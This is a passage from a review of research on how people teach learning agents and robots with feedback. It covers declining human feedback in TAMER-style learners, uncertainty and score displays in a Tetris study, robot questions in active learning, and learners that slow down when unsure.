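Arakawa and colleagues tested this with simulated teachers in a maze and in a game where a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. The teachers gave feedback late and randomly left some out. Less frequent feedback made every method worse, especially Deep TAMER, which learns from human feedback alone. In another test, the teacher permanently stopped giving feedback after 30 attempts. Deep TAMER stagnated, while DQN-TAMER kept improving. A real person took part only in a demonstration, in which a small robot car learned a maze from the person's facial expressions.

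This solution requires a task reward, which teaching by feedback was supposed to make unnecessary. It also assumes that the teacher and the task reward agree. The museum visitors who taught Mario to pick up worthless mushrooms wanted something the score did not measure. As α_h shrank, a DQN-TAMER learner would stop collecting mushrooms and go back to running right.

GUIDE replaces an absent teacher with a model of their past feedback, which could preserve a preference such as a taste for mushrooms. But if the model learns from raw scores that were already fading as the teacher became satisfied, its feedback to the learner could fade too, much as it does in TAMER.

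### Is more feedback always better?

A decline would matter less if the learner needed most of its feedback early on. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, compared advice given mainly early, mainly late or at regular intervals while a learner played 30,000 short games of Pac-Man. Early advice worked far better in their results with ten volunteers, but they report no statistical test of the difference.

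However, the design favoured early advice. The researchers steadily reduced the weight of human advice from full strength in the first game to almost nothing in the last, so even perfect late advice could have had little effect. The learner was also improving from the game's score, which left less for a late teacher to add. The result is therefore weak evidence about a TAMER learner, which gives a key press in the fifteenth minute the same weight as one in the first.

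In *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022) varied how often a simulated teacher gave feedback to simulated robot arms. The arms earned a reward for reaching a target. After each movement, the teacher checked the arm with a fixed probability between 0 and 99 percent. If the hand had moved away from the target, the learner undid the movement and tried another. The researchers then tested the learners without the teacher.

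No single feedback rate was best. For a simple arm with two joints, learners that received feedback at least 70 percent of the time eventually hit every target. For an arm with seven joints, very frequent feedback made learning much worse at first. By the time the fastest learners were missing 10 percent of targets, learners that received feedback 99 percent of the time were missing about 81 percentage points more than learners with no teacher. The learners with very frequent feedback caught up later, and the best results came from feedback about half the time.

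Harnack and colleagues suggest that a teacher who blocks almost every bad movement makes training too easy, because the learner rarely gets into awkward positions and so does not learn to get out of them alone. This risk is greater with a teacher who reverses mistakes than with one who only comments on them. A learner playing Tetris, for example, has to continue from a bad placement even if its teacher punishes the move.

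The best timing also depended on the task. For one four-joint arm, near-constant feedback cut failures by about 50 percentage points early in training but made the best result about 3 points worse. People usually teach a lot at first and then taper off, which would suit that arm. For a two-joint arm, Harnack and colleagues got better results by starting with no feedback, then raising the rate to 50 percent and finally to 99 percent, the reverse of what most people do.

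### Which silences do damage?

A teacher may stay silent because they are satisfied with a correct action or because they weren't paying attention and missed a mistake, and each rule handles these cases differently.

| How the learner treats silence | Satisfied teacher, right action | Inattentive teacher, wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Skips it (TAMER) | Keeps the action | Keeps the mistake |
| Scores it as zero | May switch to a rival | May switch to a rival |
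| Takes it as approval | Becomes surer of the action | Becomes surer of the mistake |
| Takes it as criticism | Turns against the action | Turns against the mistake |
| Makes no change to the policy (COACH) | Keeps the action | Keeps the mistake |

The learner receives identical input in both columns, so no rule gives the right result in both. The learner needs other information to tell the cases apart, such as whether anyone is watching or how well it is scoring on the task.

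When that information is missing, skipping silence is usually the safer choice. If the learner skips silence, a decline in feedback is harmless as long as it already acts well in the situations it will meet. The decline hurts a learner that is still poor, as many of the Tetris learners were at the end of the second experiment by Knox and colleagues. It also hurts if the task later changes, because a learner that was good enough when its teacher left can meet situations nobody has taught it to handle. Unless the learner has a task reward to learn from, it can then improve only if someone starts teaching again.

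## Does showing the learner's uncertainty or its score keep people teaching?

A teacher who sees only the learner's moves has to guess what effect their key presses have had. The learner may not yet have had a chance to show that a correction worked, and a slight improvement in its play may not be visible. Li and colleagues thought people would teach longer and better if the screen also showed information about the learner's progress, much as a student's questions show a schoolteacher where the student is confused.

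Li, Hung and colleagues tested two displays, one showing the learner's uncertainty and the other its score, in the Tetris study where all 16 teachers with the ordinary display had stopped teaching by time step 2,800. *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* reported the first results in 2013. The longer 2015 article added a simulation to explain why one of the displays seemed to backfire.

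### Two graphs above the Tetris board

The researchers recruited 70 people aged 19 to 63 and divided them at random into three groups. Of the 51 people they analysed, 16 saw the ordinary display, 19 also saw a graph of the learner's uncertainty and 16 also saw a graph of its scores. Everyone could pause the game and change how fast the pieces fell. In all three groups the screen flashed blue for approval and red for disapproval, so even the ordinary display confirmed each key press.

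Both graphs were rows of bars above the board, and the researchers made them look alike so that appearance would not explain any difference in their effects. In the uncertainty graph, each bar stood for one piece. A pink bar showed how uncertain the learner was about its next placement. If the teacher gave feedback, the program recalculated the uncertainty and redrew the bar in dark blue at its new height. The vertical axis was labeled only "high" and "low".

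The height of each bar in the score graph showed the number of rows cleared in one game. The pink bar for the current game grew as the learner cleared rows, and the dark blue bars beside it showed earlier games.

All three groups trained the same TAMER program, which did not use the numbers on the graphs, so if one group ended up with better learners, the cause had to be its teachers' feedback or chance.

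### What did people do with the graphs?

Both groups with a graph trained for longer and gave more feedback, but in very different proportions. Li and colleagues reported the first three rows of this table, and the last two follow from them:

| Compared with the ordinary display | Score graph | Uncertainty graph |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 2.2 times | 1.3 times |
| Time steps | 5.7 times | 2.7 times |
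| Key presses | 1.7 times | 3.9 times |
| Key presses per minute | 0.8 times | 3.0 times |
| Key presses per time step | 0.3 times | 1.4 times |

People who saw the score graph seem to have spent much of their extra time watching. Those who saw the uncertainty graph stayed only a little longer but were much busier.

The score graph may have encouraged watching because a good learner takes a long time to finish a game. Each piece adds four blocks and each completed row removes ten, so clearing a row takes 2.5 pieces on average. This group's final learners cleared an average of 1,242 rows per game, which takes about 3,100 pieces. A teacher who wanted to see how high the pink bar would go in a game that long had to watch more time steps than any teacher with the ordinary display trained for. Speeding up the game would shorten the wait, and the teachers with the score graph got through about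 2.6 times as many pieces per minute.

The exact ratios are uncertain because the 2015 article gives the score group's training time as "2.2 times more", while the 2013 paper gives it as "220% more", which would literally mean 3.2 times as long. If all the figures are increases rather than ratios, the score group pressed keys 40 percent as often per time step as the ordinary-display group, and the uncertainty group pressed them 31 percent more often. The contrast between the groups holds under either reading.

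It is reasonably clear that the score graph kept people training longer and that the uncertainty graph got them to press more keys, but less clear that either graph did both. Li and colleagues had predicted that both graphs would increase engagement, so they used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Stricter two-sided tests would double the p-values. The score group's extra training time and the uncertainty group's extra key presses would still pass the usual 0.05 threshold, but the uncertainty group's extra training time (p = 0.10) and the score group's extra key presses (p = 0.07) would not.

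Feedback still declined in both groups, but it fell much more slowly in the group that saw the uncertainty graph. After 6,000 time steps, that group was still giving more feedback than the others.

### More feedback, but not better learners

The uncertainty group gave the most feedback but trained the worst learners. In tests without a teacher, its learners' final policies cleared an average of 645 rows per game, compared with 927 for the group that saw the ordinary display and 1,242 for the group that saw the score graph.

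Neither graph's result differed significantly from the ordinary display's (p = 0.24 for the uncertainty graph and 0.27 for the score graph), although the gaps look large. Tetris scores vary greatly between learners, and each group had fewer than 20 learners. The 95 percent confidence intervals, estimated from the p-values, run from about 700 rows worse to 1,300 rows better for the score graph, and from about 1,100 rows worse to 500 rows better for the uncertainty graph.

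The t statistics printed beside the p-values can't be used to check them. For the score graph, Li and colleagues give t = 1.70 with 30 degrees of freedom, which would correspond to a one-sided p-value of 0.05, not the reported 0.27. The printed t statistics match the thresholds for significance, so the researchers seem to have reported those instead of the observed values.

Li and colleagues write in the abstract that performance "increases only in response to the addition of performance-oriented information", which is more than their data support. In the article they acknowledge that the differences are not significant, but point out that the score group was consistently ahead during training and the uncertainty group consistently behind. This consistency adds little evidence, because each point on a group's curve comes from the same learners. A few skilled teachers who happened to be in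 the score group could have kept it ahead throughout.

Li and colleagues also found that the learners stopped improving after about the first 600 time steps. The average teacher with the ordinary display may have stopped too early by the measures of engagement, but the people who went on for thousands more steps seem to have gained little. If the score graph did produce better learners, it probably did so by changing what people taught in the early games rather than by keeping them teaching for days.

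### How one key press lowers the uncertainty bar

The learner's "uncertainty" was a measure of how unfamiliar the current board was. The program described each board with 46 numbers, such as the height of each column and the number of holes. It then found the three most similar boards on which the teacher had already given feedback, and calculated:

U = 0.55d₁ + 0.30d₂ + 0.15d₃

Here d₁ is the distance to the most similar of these boards, d₂ to the second most similar and d₃ to the third. The program calculated each distance by squaring the difference between the two boards on each of the 46 numbers, adding the squares and taking the square root.

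Suppose the three distances are 10, 20 and 40. The uncertainty is 5.5 + 6 + 6 = 17.5. When the teacher presses a key, the current board counts as one that has received feedback. Its distance from itself is zero, so the three nearest distances become 0, 10 and 20, and the uncertainty drops to 0 + 3 + 3 = 6.

Praising a terrible placement lowers the bar by the same two-thirds as punishing it, because the formula includes neither the teacher's verdict nor the learner's prediction of it. The formula doesn't include the placement either, so once a teacher has judged one placement on a board, the learner is supposedly more certain about every other placement on that board, including ones it has never tried.

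The formula also rewards feedback on unfamiliar boards. If the current board is familiar, with distances of 1, 2 and 4, a key press lowers the uncertainty from 1.75 to 0.6, a drop of 1.15, compared with 11.5 in the earlier example. A teacher who enjoys seeing the bar fall can make it fall ten times as far by responding to the unfamiliar board, even if they have no opinion about the move.

Li and colleagues knew the measure was crude. They chose it because they expected it to draw the most feedback, and they reasoned that feedback on many different boards would also help the learner.

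### Where did the extra feedback go?

To find out what the extra key presses were for, the researchers compared the boards on which each group had given feedback. Each board was described by 46 features, too many to plot directly, so they used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of features along which the data vary most. They then plotted every board on the two main combinations.

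One combination, which accounted for 45 percent of the variation, mostly reflected how high the stack was and how many holes it had. The other accounted for about 9 percent and reflected the stack's shape, which ranged from n-shaped (piled up in the middle) to u-shaped (piled up at the sides).

For about the first 300 time steps, the three groups gave feedback on similar boards. After that, people with the score graph concentrated on fairly level stacks, while people with the uncertainty graph responded to a much wider range of shapes. The uncertainty group gave a lot of feedback on n-shaped stacks, and Li and colleagues thought this feedback would do little to help the learner. Within that group, teachers with more focused feedback had better learners.

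This fits the idea that people were giving feedback to change the bar, but other explanations are possible. A group that gives 3.9 times as much feedback will cover a wider range of boards even if its teachers are no less selective. Poor learners also build odd stacks more often, so feedback on odd stacks could be a result of bad play rather than its cause. Li and colleagues reply that the groups had already diverged while the learners were still improving and should have been seeing similar boards. That makes the second explanation less likely, although by step 300 the learners had already received different feedback.

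The plots can be misleading because the researchers drew the boards with feedback in colour on top of the boards without feedback in black. The coloured area shows where people gave feedback at least sometimes, but not what share of the boards in that area got any. The researchers did not report a statistical test of the difference in spread.

### Adding random key presses to real sessions

Li and colleagues then simulated what would happen if people sometimes pressed a key only to lower the displayed bar. A simulated teacher who thinks a placement is good or bad gives honest feedback. A teacher with no strong opinion usually stays silent, but with probability ε presses approve or disapprove at random.

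They tested the idea as follows:

1. They took the recorded sessions of the 16 people with the ordinary display, whom the uncertainty graph could not have distracted.
2. They treated every silence in those sessions as a neutral opinion and replaced a share ε of them with random feedback.
3. They trained new learners on the altered sessions, making ten altered versions of each.
4. They compared the new learners' uncertainty and final scores with those of the real uncertainty group, for values of ε from 0.1 to 0.5.

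As ε rose, uncertainty and scores both fell. With ε at 0.25, both were close to the real group's averages. Random presses on a quarter of the silent time steps would therefore be enough to produce the low uncertainty and low Tetris scores seen in the learners people had trained with the uncertainty graph.

Random presses can harm learning. Take the learner from the earlier example of silence scored as zero, which values a good action at 1 and its rival at 0.6 and moves a fifth of the way towards each new label. A random approval leaves the good action at 1. A random disapproval lowers it to 0.6, level with the rival, and a second lowers it to 0.28. After one random press, the action's value averages 0.8, the same as after a score of zero. A teacher who fills silences with random presses therefore loses the protection TAMER gets from skipping them, and also adds noise.

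The simulation matches the real group less well when the researchers track uncertainty over time. An ε of 0.25 fits the first 400 time steps, but after that the real group's uncertainty was lower than in the simulation, and 0.5 fits better. Li and colleagues suggest that people became more distracted once the learner had stopped improving. This is plausible, since a teacher with nothing left to correct can still make the bar go down. But choosing a different ε for each part of the session also makes the model easier to fit.

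The simulation shows that careless feedback could explain the low scores, but not that people actually gave it. Other habits might explain the scores equally well, such as approving of every placement that wasn't obviously bad. The model also counts silence as a neutral opinion, though some silent teachers may have been satisfied or looking away. A more direct test would have been to compare the uncertainty group's feedback with experts' ratings of the same placements, and check whether the group was less accurate when the bar was high. The difference in final scores might also be due to chance.

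### Do you get what you measure?

In the Tetris study, people who saw the learner's score trained learners that scored higher, while people who saw its uncertainty reduced the uncertainty but trained learners that scored lower. Li and colleagues sum up these findings with a maxim from research on organisations, "you get what you measure". People who see a number try to improve it and pay less attention to goals that nobody is measuring. A manager who counts the lines of code each programmer writes may get longer programs instead of better ones.

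The maxim is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The gain in scores was not significant. The drop in uncertainty was almost guaranteed, because the formula lowers uncertainty as feedback increases. A teacher who pressed more keys out of pity for a confused learner would have lowered the uncertainty bar just as well as one who was trying to lower it.

How quickly a bar responds may matter more than what it measures. The uncertainty bar reacted to each key press within one piece, while the score bar could take many pieces to show any benefit. People might press keys just because something on the screen moves in response. The study could have tested this with a fourth group, who saw a bar that dropped after every press but had no stated meaning. If that group had pressed keys as often as the uncertainty group, the maxim would not be needed to explain the extra feedback.

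There is little evidence that the teachers' personalities mattered. Of the 51 people, 38 completed a questionnaire about competitiveness and empathy. Li and colleagues expected competitive people to work harder with the score graph, but competitiveness was not significantly related to the amount of feedback or the learner's performance in any group. In the uncertainty group, more empathetic people trained learners that performed worse (r = −0.73, p = 0.004), perhaps because they tried too hard to reduce the learner's uncertainty. However, the researchers tested 24 correlations, and this one would not be significant after a standard correction for testing so many. The more empathetic people in this group also did not give significantly more feedback.

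A later experiment gives a reason to doubt that a performance display is enough. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, 150 people taught a virtual robot the concepts needed for a puzzle, such as "blue" or "three different shapes", by showing it sets of three tokens. After each of up to 25 rounds, one group found out whether the robot had learned a concept. Another got a score based on whether the robot had learned what the teacher meant to teach, and the third group got neither.

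People who knew only whether the robot had learned something reached 73 percent of the maximum score, and those without this information reached 68 percent (p = 0.17). People whose feedback took into account what they meant to teach reached 81 percent. For example, someone who wanted to teach "large" but showed three small tokens would have taught the robot "small". Being told only that the robot had learned something would have encouraged this mistake, but they would have seen it from the intention-based score.

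The advantage of intention-based feedback over the simple report was barely significant on a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.10. Intention-based feedback did not make teaching more pleasant either, with average frustration between 4.3 and 4.6 out of 5 in all three groups. Because people had a fixed number of rounds, the experiment provides little evidence about which display would keep them teaching if they could leave.

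### Has anyone repeated the score-graph experiment?

The closest thing to a replication comes from the same research group. In *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents*, Li, Hung and colleagues (2014) had 85 Facebook users train learners with an ordinary display, a display of the learner's own scores, or one of two displays that added a leaderboard. The comparison between the first two displays repeats the one in the Tetris study.

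Li and colleagues report that people with a leaderboard trained for longer than the others, but they give no average or test for the score display on its own. Their plots of training time use a logarithmic scale, on which even a doubling looks small. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a score graph without a leaderboard keeps people teaching.

The museum study doesn't help answer this question either, because every visitor saw a score graph and so its effect could not be tested. Li, Hung and Whiteson (2015), in *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward*, still present the study as large-scale support for their earlier findings, including the value of giving teachers information about the learner. The study does show that a score graph does not prevent feedback from dropping sharply within 15 minutes.

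Displays have had better results with physical robots, where studies have usually measured how well people taught. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) includes a case study in which people taught a robot arm to assemble the legs of a chair. Each person taught with no added display, with a monitor showing what the robot had learned, and with an augmented-reality headset and a vibrating or squeezing wristband. The robot made smaller errors after training with either display, and people found it more trustworthy and easier to understand. Here the displays helped people teach, because teachers who could see what the robot had misunderstood knew what to correct.

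### Would a better measure of uncertainty avoid the harm?

Li and colleagues planned to try other measures of uncertainty. One improvement would be to make the bar depend on whether the teacher's feedback is consistent. For example, the program could train several copies of the learner on different parts of the feedback and display how much their predictions disagree. The copies would agree more after ten approvals of similar placements, but would keep disagreeing if the teacher gave five approvals and five disapprovals at random. Teachers could then no longer reliably lower the bar by pressing keys at random.

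Consistent feedback can still be inaccurate. If a teacher approved of everything, the copies would soon agree perfectly, but the learner would play terribly. No measure based only on the teacher's feedback can rule this out, because the program has no independent way to check whether that feedback is right.

It would also help if the bar ignored uncertainty that doesn't affect the learner's choice. If a learner predicts feedback of 0.9 for one placement and somewhere between −0.5 and 0.2 for the alternatives, it is uncertain about the alternatives but not about what to do. The bar could stay low in such cases and rise only when the predictions for the best two placements are close. People would then see fewer high bars and have less reason to press a key when they had no opinion. But feedback might also decline faster, since people pressed keys so often with the crude measure partly because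 it prompted them for feedback everywhere.

Judging a display by the number it shows can mislead researchers as well as teachers. In *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning* (2022), people guiding a robot's arm felt its uncertainty through a soft display, either wrapped around the arm or lying on a table, or saw it on a computer screen. The researchers measured improvement by how much each demonstration reduced the robot's uncertainty. The uncertainty graph in the Tetris study would have been a success by that standard. Guiding an arm through a movement takes more thought than pressing a key, so people may be less likely to do it carelessly, but a separate test of the robot's performance would be more convincing.

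Some recent displays assess the teaching itself. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) describes a system that shows people, through sight and touch, whether the robot could copy a movement as they demonstrate it. A careless demonstration does not improve this signal. The researchers also judged the display by how often the robot succeeded after learning from the demonstrations, so they did not have to rely on the displayed number.

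Other current work on showing people how well a robot performs is more about customers than teachers. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), most people in an online survey found each kind of performance information useful, and visitors to a university lobby answered similar questions beside a robot that put soup cans on a shelf. They were judging whether they would want to use the robot, so their answers don't show whether seeing a success rate would make anyone train it for longer.

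In the most informative recent test, the learner expressed its uncertainty in words. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, asked people to teach a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins. A rule might be that red cards go in bin 1, blue cards in bin 2 and green cards in either. After each card, the learner made a statement about one part of the rule, beginning with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if", depending on how confident it was.

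People teaching such a rule tend to keep sorting red and blue cards because they know the rule is about colour and forget that the learner may not have ruled out shape. One version of the learner therefore estimated what the teacher thought it had learned. When the teacher seemed too optimistic, the learner added a correction. If the rule was about shape, for example, it might report that shape seemed to be the point of the lesson but that it could not yet rule out colour.

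Callaghan and colleagues compared this learner with two others that also expressed their confidence but did not estimate the teacher's beliefs. To keep the amount of information similar, these two learners sometimes made two statements about their confidence instead of one. All 30 people in the analysis taught all three learners. The card they placed after a correction gave the learner significantly more information than the cards they placed after two ordinary statements. They also rated the messages from the learner that estimated their beliefs as more useful.

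Careless teaching could reduce the Tetris bar much more easily than it could reduce this uncertainty. The program accepted only placements that obeyed the rule, so people could not give false information, and a card that ruled nothing out left the learner as unsure as before. That might explain why expressing doubt helped here and seemed to do harm in Tetris. But all three learners expressed their confidence, so Callaghan and colleagues did not test whether expressing it was better than not expressing it.

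The teachers also had trouble seeing the improvement. They were no more confident that the learner understood them and did not find the teaching more pleasant. Many said the three learners were equally easy to teach or impossible to tell apart. Session length did not differ significantly either.

However, people earned a bonus of up to a dollar for stopping as soon as the learner knew the rule, so longer sessions were not the aim. They tended to need fewer cards with the learner that corrected them, although the overall difference between the three learners was not significant (p = 0.08). An accurate display of uncertainty can show a teacher that there is nothing left to teach, and researchers who judged the display by training time or the amount of feedback would then count it as a failure.

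## Do questions, pauses and gestures from the learner keep teachers involved?

An uncertainty bar shows that a learner needs help, but the teacher has to work out what kind. A learner can also ask for particular input, slow down to give the teacher time to respond, or look at what it is about to act on. These signals might lead people to give more feedback, give better feedback or enjoy teaching more, but a signal that does one of these may not do the others.

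### Questions that people didn't recognise

Most research on learners' questions uses active learning, in which the learner chooses the examples that the teacher labels. Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz (2010), in *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, tried this with Simon, a humanoid robot whose ears light up. People taught Simon names for pairs of paper shapes, such as "snowman" for a small circle above a large one. The teacher arranged two shapes on a table, then either told Simon whether they made a snowman or tested Simon by asking whether they did. Labelling an example differs from judging what a robot has just done, but both depend on the teacher's willingness to continue.

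Simon could not speak in this pilot study. To ask about a new pair, it pointed at the shape to be replaced, looked towards a group of other shapes and lit its ears in the colour it was requesting. Five of the seven people who taught this version did not realise that the gestures were questions. Some thought that red ears meant Simon was angry. Two other people taught a version that asked no questions.

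| Teachers | Average accuracy | Average total time |
|---|---|---|
| Two who understood the questions | 94% | 20 minutes |
| Two whose robot asked nothing | 80% | 25 minutes |
| Five who misunderstood the questions | 71% | 32 minutes |

The people who misunderstood the gestures taught for longest and got the worst results, so a researcher who measured engagement by training time alone would have counted the gestures as a success. About 30 percent of these people's examples gave Simon no new information, compared with 16 percent for the pair whose robot asked nothing. Chao and colleagues think the gestures made people believe Simon was keeping track of what it needed, so they stopped working through the possibilities systematically. With so few people, none of these differences is statistically significant.

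The two people who understood also had reservations. One did everything Simon asked and taught all four names perfectly, but when the questions stopped, became sceptical and ran many tests. The other thought Simon's requests were inefficient and felt like "disobeying" them, but sometimes gave in out of pity.

### Asking every time, sometimes or on request

In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) then gave Simon a voice so that it could ask, for example, for the teacher to replace the bottom piece with a large pink circle. Each of 24 people taught four versions of the robot. One never asked questions, and another asked after every labelled example. A third asked only when the teacher's examples had stopped helping or few useful examples remained. The fourth waited for the teacher to ask whether it had any questions. The researchers told the teachers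 they did not have to do what Simon asked.

Questions can help because teachers struggle to keep track of what they have covered. Each of the 552 possible pairs had six features: the colour, shape and size of the two pieces. Once Simon has seen one correct pair, each feature might matter or not, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 possible rules. A good question halves the remaining rules, so the first example and six answers are enough to find the right one.

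A perfect teacher would need only five examples for a rule with three relevant features. The first two would be correct pairs that differ in every irrelevant feature, and the other three would each break one part of the rule. Few people teach this way without instruction.

| When Simon asked | Final accuracy | People who taught the exact rule | Examples needed to teach it | Enjoyment (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
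| Never | 78% | 6 of 24 | 10.7 | 4.9 |
| After every example | 100% | 24 of 24 | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| When it judged a question useful | 99% | 23 of 24 | 8.4 | 5.5 |
| When the teacher invited questions | 98% | 20 of 24 | 9.3 | 6.0 |

These figures come from Cakmak's thesis, which covers the same experiment. Simon learned significantly better with questions than without them, but the three ways of asking did not differ significantly. Everyone taught the silent version first, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Each version also learned a different rule, and some people found certain rules more intuitive. Still, practice alone seems unlikely to explain why the number of people who taught the exact rule rose from 6 to at least 20.

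The questions improved the teaching but did not make people teach more. Sessions averaged about 20 steps with every version, and the silent robot's sessions were the longest, at 6.8 minutes compared with 5.5 to 6.3. People overestimated the silent robot's accuracy by about 10 percentage points, which probably led many to stop too early. They underestimated the accuracy of the other versions by 4 to 6 points and often kept teaching after Simon had learned the rule. A question shows that the learner still needs something, but people did not seem to trust a lack of questions as a sign that it had finished learning.

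### Did constant questions annoy people?

Bignold and colleagues cite this line of research as evidence that people become frustrated and bored when a learner bombards them with questions "over an extended period". Two of the remarks they quote, about people turning their brains off and losing track of what they were teaching, match comments about the version of Simon that asked a question after every example. But those sessions averaged only five and a half minutes, so they show that constant questions can irritate people quickly but don't show what happens to feedback over an hour or a week.

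People disagreed about the version that asked questions constantly. One found the questions annoying and another felt unnecessary, while a third liked it because "I didn't have to think". On average, people enjoyed it as much as the version that asked only when it judged a question useful, but they felt less in control. On a scale where 7 meant that Simon had complete control, they rated it 4.5 and the other two questioning versions 3.3.

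The version that asked questions only when invited was the most popular, and people enjoyed it significantly more than the silent robot. When Cakmak and colleagues asked people to choose between this version and the one that decided for itself when to ask, two-thirds preferred to control the questions. The researchers did not offer the version that asked constantly, so this result does not show that people prefer fewer questions.

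A learner that asks questions only when invited would probably do little to keep a teacher who is losing interest, because someone who no longer bothers to press a key is unlikely to invite questions. Even in these short sessions, some people forgot to invite them, and fewer people taught the exact rule than with the other two questioning versions.

### Which questions do people answer?

In a study by Cakmak and colleagues, people answered 79 percent of the robot Simon's questions when it asked after every example, 69 percent when it decided when to ask, and 66 percent when they had invited the question themselves. The researchers had expected people to answer a larger share if Simon asked fewer questions.

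The explanation seems to be that some questions were useless. Simon could ask people to change only one piece at a time, so it sometimes requested a pair it already understood as a step towards one it did not. Such requests made up about 7 percent of questions from the version that asked constantly, but 26 percent from the version that chose when to ask. That version asked later, when few useful pairs remained and they were harder to reach in one step.

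Whether people answered Simon depended far more on how useful its questions were than on how often it asked them. People answered 84 percent of the constant questioner's useful questions and 87 percent of the selective version's, but only 9 and 17 percent of their useless ones, respectively. Some people noticed that a question was useless when they tested Simon on the pair it had requested and found that it could already answer correctly.

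Cakmak and colleagues also suggest that people who take charge at the start may be reluctant to give up control later. This could be a problem for a learner that starts asking questions only after feedback has fallen, because by then the teacher may have their own plan and even a useful question might seem like an interruption.

### Questions that suit the teacher

The questions that would teach a robot the most can be hard for people to answer. Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki (2019), in *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning*, argue that choosing questions only for their value to the robot can slow teachers down and cause mistakes. They had 26 people teach a Nao robot that used one of three strategies: asking about whatever it was most uncertain of, asking questions that followed on from one another to reduce the teacher's workload, or combining the two. The combination offered a good compromise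 between the robot's learning and the workload people experienced.

A household robot, for example, could finish its questions about cups before asking about lamps, even if a question about lamps would be slightly more informative. The teacher would then not have to keep switching subjects.

A question that helps the robot learn can also mislead the teacher about what it already knows. *Here's What I've Learned* (2022) looks at robots that show people several behaviours and ask which they prefer. In one example, a robot knows where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. To learn about height, it might show two ways of carrying a plate that both end in the wrong place. The teacher could reasonably conclude that the robot doesn't know where the dishes go, and waste time teaching it again. The paper proposes choosing questions that also show people what the robot has already learned.

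A more direct question might avoid the confusion. *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) distinguishes requests for a label, requests for a demonstration and questions about a particular feature. If the dish-stacking robot asked whether the height mattered, the teacher would have no reason to think it was confused about the stack.

Even good questions may not make people want to teach for longer. In Callaghan and colleagues' study, the learner got more informative examples from its teachers, but teaching it was no more pleasant. The classroom study by Tarakli and colleagues can't show whether a learner's requests make people want to keep teaching, because the children had to answer every one.

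### Slowing down when unsure

Questions interrupt the task, but a learner can also ask for feedback by pausing. In *A Need for Speed*, Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016) had people use rewards and punishments to teach a virtual dog commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room". The dog moved slowly when it was unsure what to do and quickly when it was confident.

The program measured the dog's uncertainty by its entropy:

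H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

Here p(a) is the probability, given the feedback so far, that action a is the best one. If the dog is certain, H is zero. In the simplest of the three versions that the researchers designed, the time per step was:

T = T_fast + (T_slow − T_fast) × H

Suppose the fastest step takes half a second and the slow setting is two seconds. If two actions are equally likely to be best, H is 0.69 and the dog's step takes about 1.5 seconds. Once one of them is 95 percent likely to be best, H falls to 0.20 and the step takes 0.8 seconds.

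In an experiment with 60 people, Peng and colleagues found that a dog that changed its speed did better than fixed-speed dogs on several measures. Changing the speed could also get people to give more explicit feedback where the dog was most uncertain.

The pauses could have this effect even if people did not understand them. A teacher who presses a key every four seconds, whatever the dog does, will press once every eight steps if each step takes half a second, but once every two steps if each takes two seconds. Slowing down in uncertain situations would therefore concentrate feedback where the dog needs it most. It would also raise the amount of feedback per step without making the teacher more interested.

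A dog that is always slow may not have the same advantage. *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback* reports an earlier experiment by Peng, Loftin and colleagues, in which 30 online workers trained dogs that took large or small steps at a fast or slow pace. People did 37 percent less training with the slow dogs, and the researchers suggest that the slowness tired them. But the slow dogs learned 91 to 93 percent of their tasks, compared with 78 to 91 percent for the fast dogs, so they may have needed less training. The difference in success was not significant (p = 0.08). The 37 percent is also uncertain, because the training sessions add up to 352 when divided by type of dog but 307 when divided by command.

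The fast dogs with small steps had the most trouble, possibly because they could not keep up with their teachers. If someone punished the dog twice in quick succession, the first punishment could make it choose a new action, and the second could arrive before the dog had carried it out. The program would then count the second punishment against the new action. A pause at the right moment would give the teacher time to see that the first punishment had worked.

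Changing speed also suits the way people's feedback declines, because a dog that speeds up as it becomes confident takes up less of the teacher's time with actions that no longer need feedback. In the earlier experiment, explicit feedback fell over time in 70 percent of the 54 tasks that people trained more than once. In most of these cases, the dog had reached its goal in one session before people reduced their feedback in the next.

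Overly long pauses can also frustrate teachers. *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) lists response speed among the main influences on teachers' satisfaction, along with how reliably the learner follows advice and how much instruction it needs. The paper recommends only a short delay before the learner responds.

### Showing the next move

A pause shows that a learner is unsure, but not what it is about to do. Thomaz and Breazeal (2008) had a learner use its gaze to show its next intended action, which cut redundant guidance. A teacher who can see that the learner is about to do the right thing doesn't need to intervene. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) reports that the gaze also helped people give more informative rewards, which sped up learning.

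Huang and colleagues adapted the idea to teaching by example, in which the person acts and the learner watches. They asked 87 online workers to teach a character to sort objects into three bins, using as few examples as possible. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin with the same shape. When the teacher picked an object, the character moved to the bin it predicted, so the teacher could see whether the prediction was right before the object went into the correct bin.

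Each person taught first without this signal and then with it. Some taught a character that began with a strong bias toward putting every object in the nearest bin. The signal showed them that it was getting the outer ring wrong, so they gave more examples from that ring, and it learned better. Others taught a character that began with no preference. The signal helped them judge more accurately what it had learned but did not improve its learning. Since the signal always came second, practice may have contributed to the gains, although everyone had completed a practice task and a quiz on the rules beforehand.

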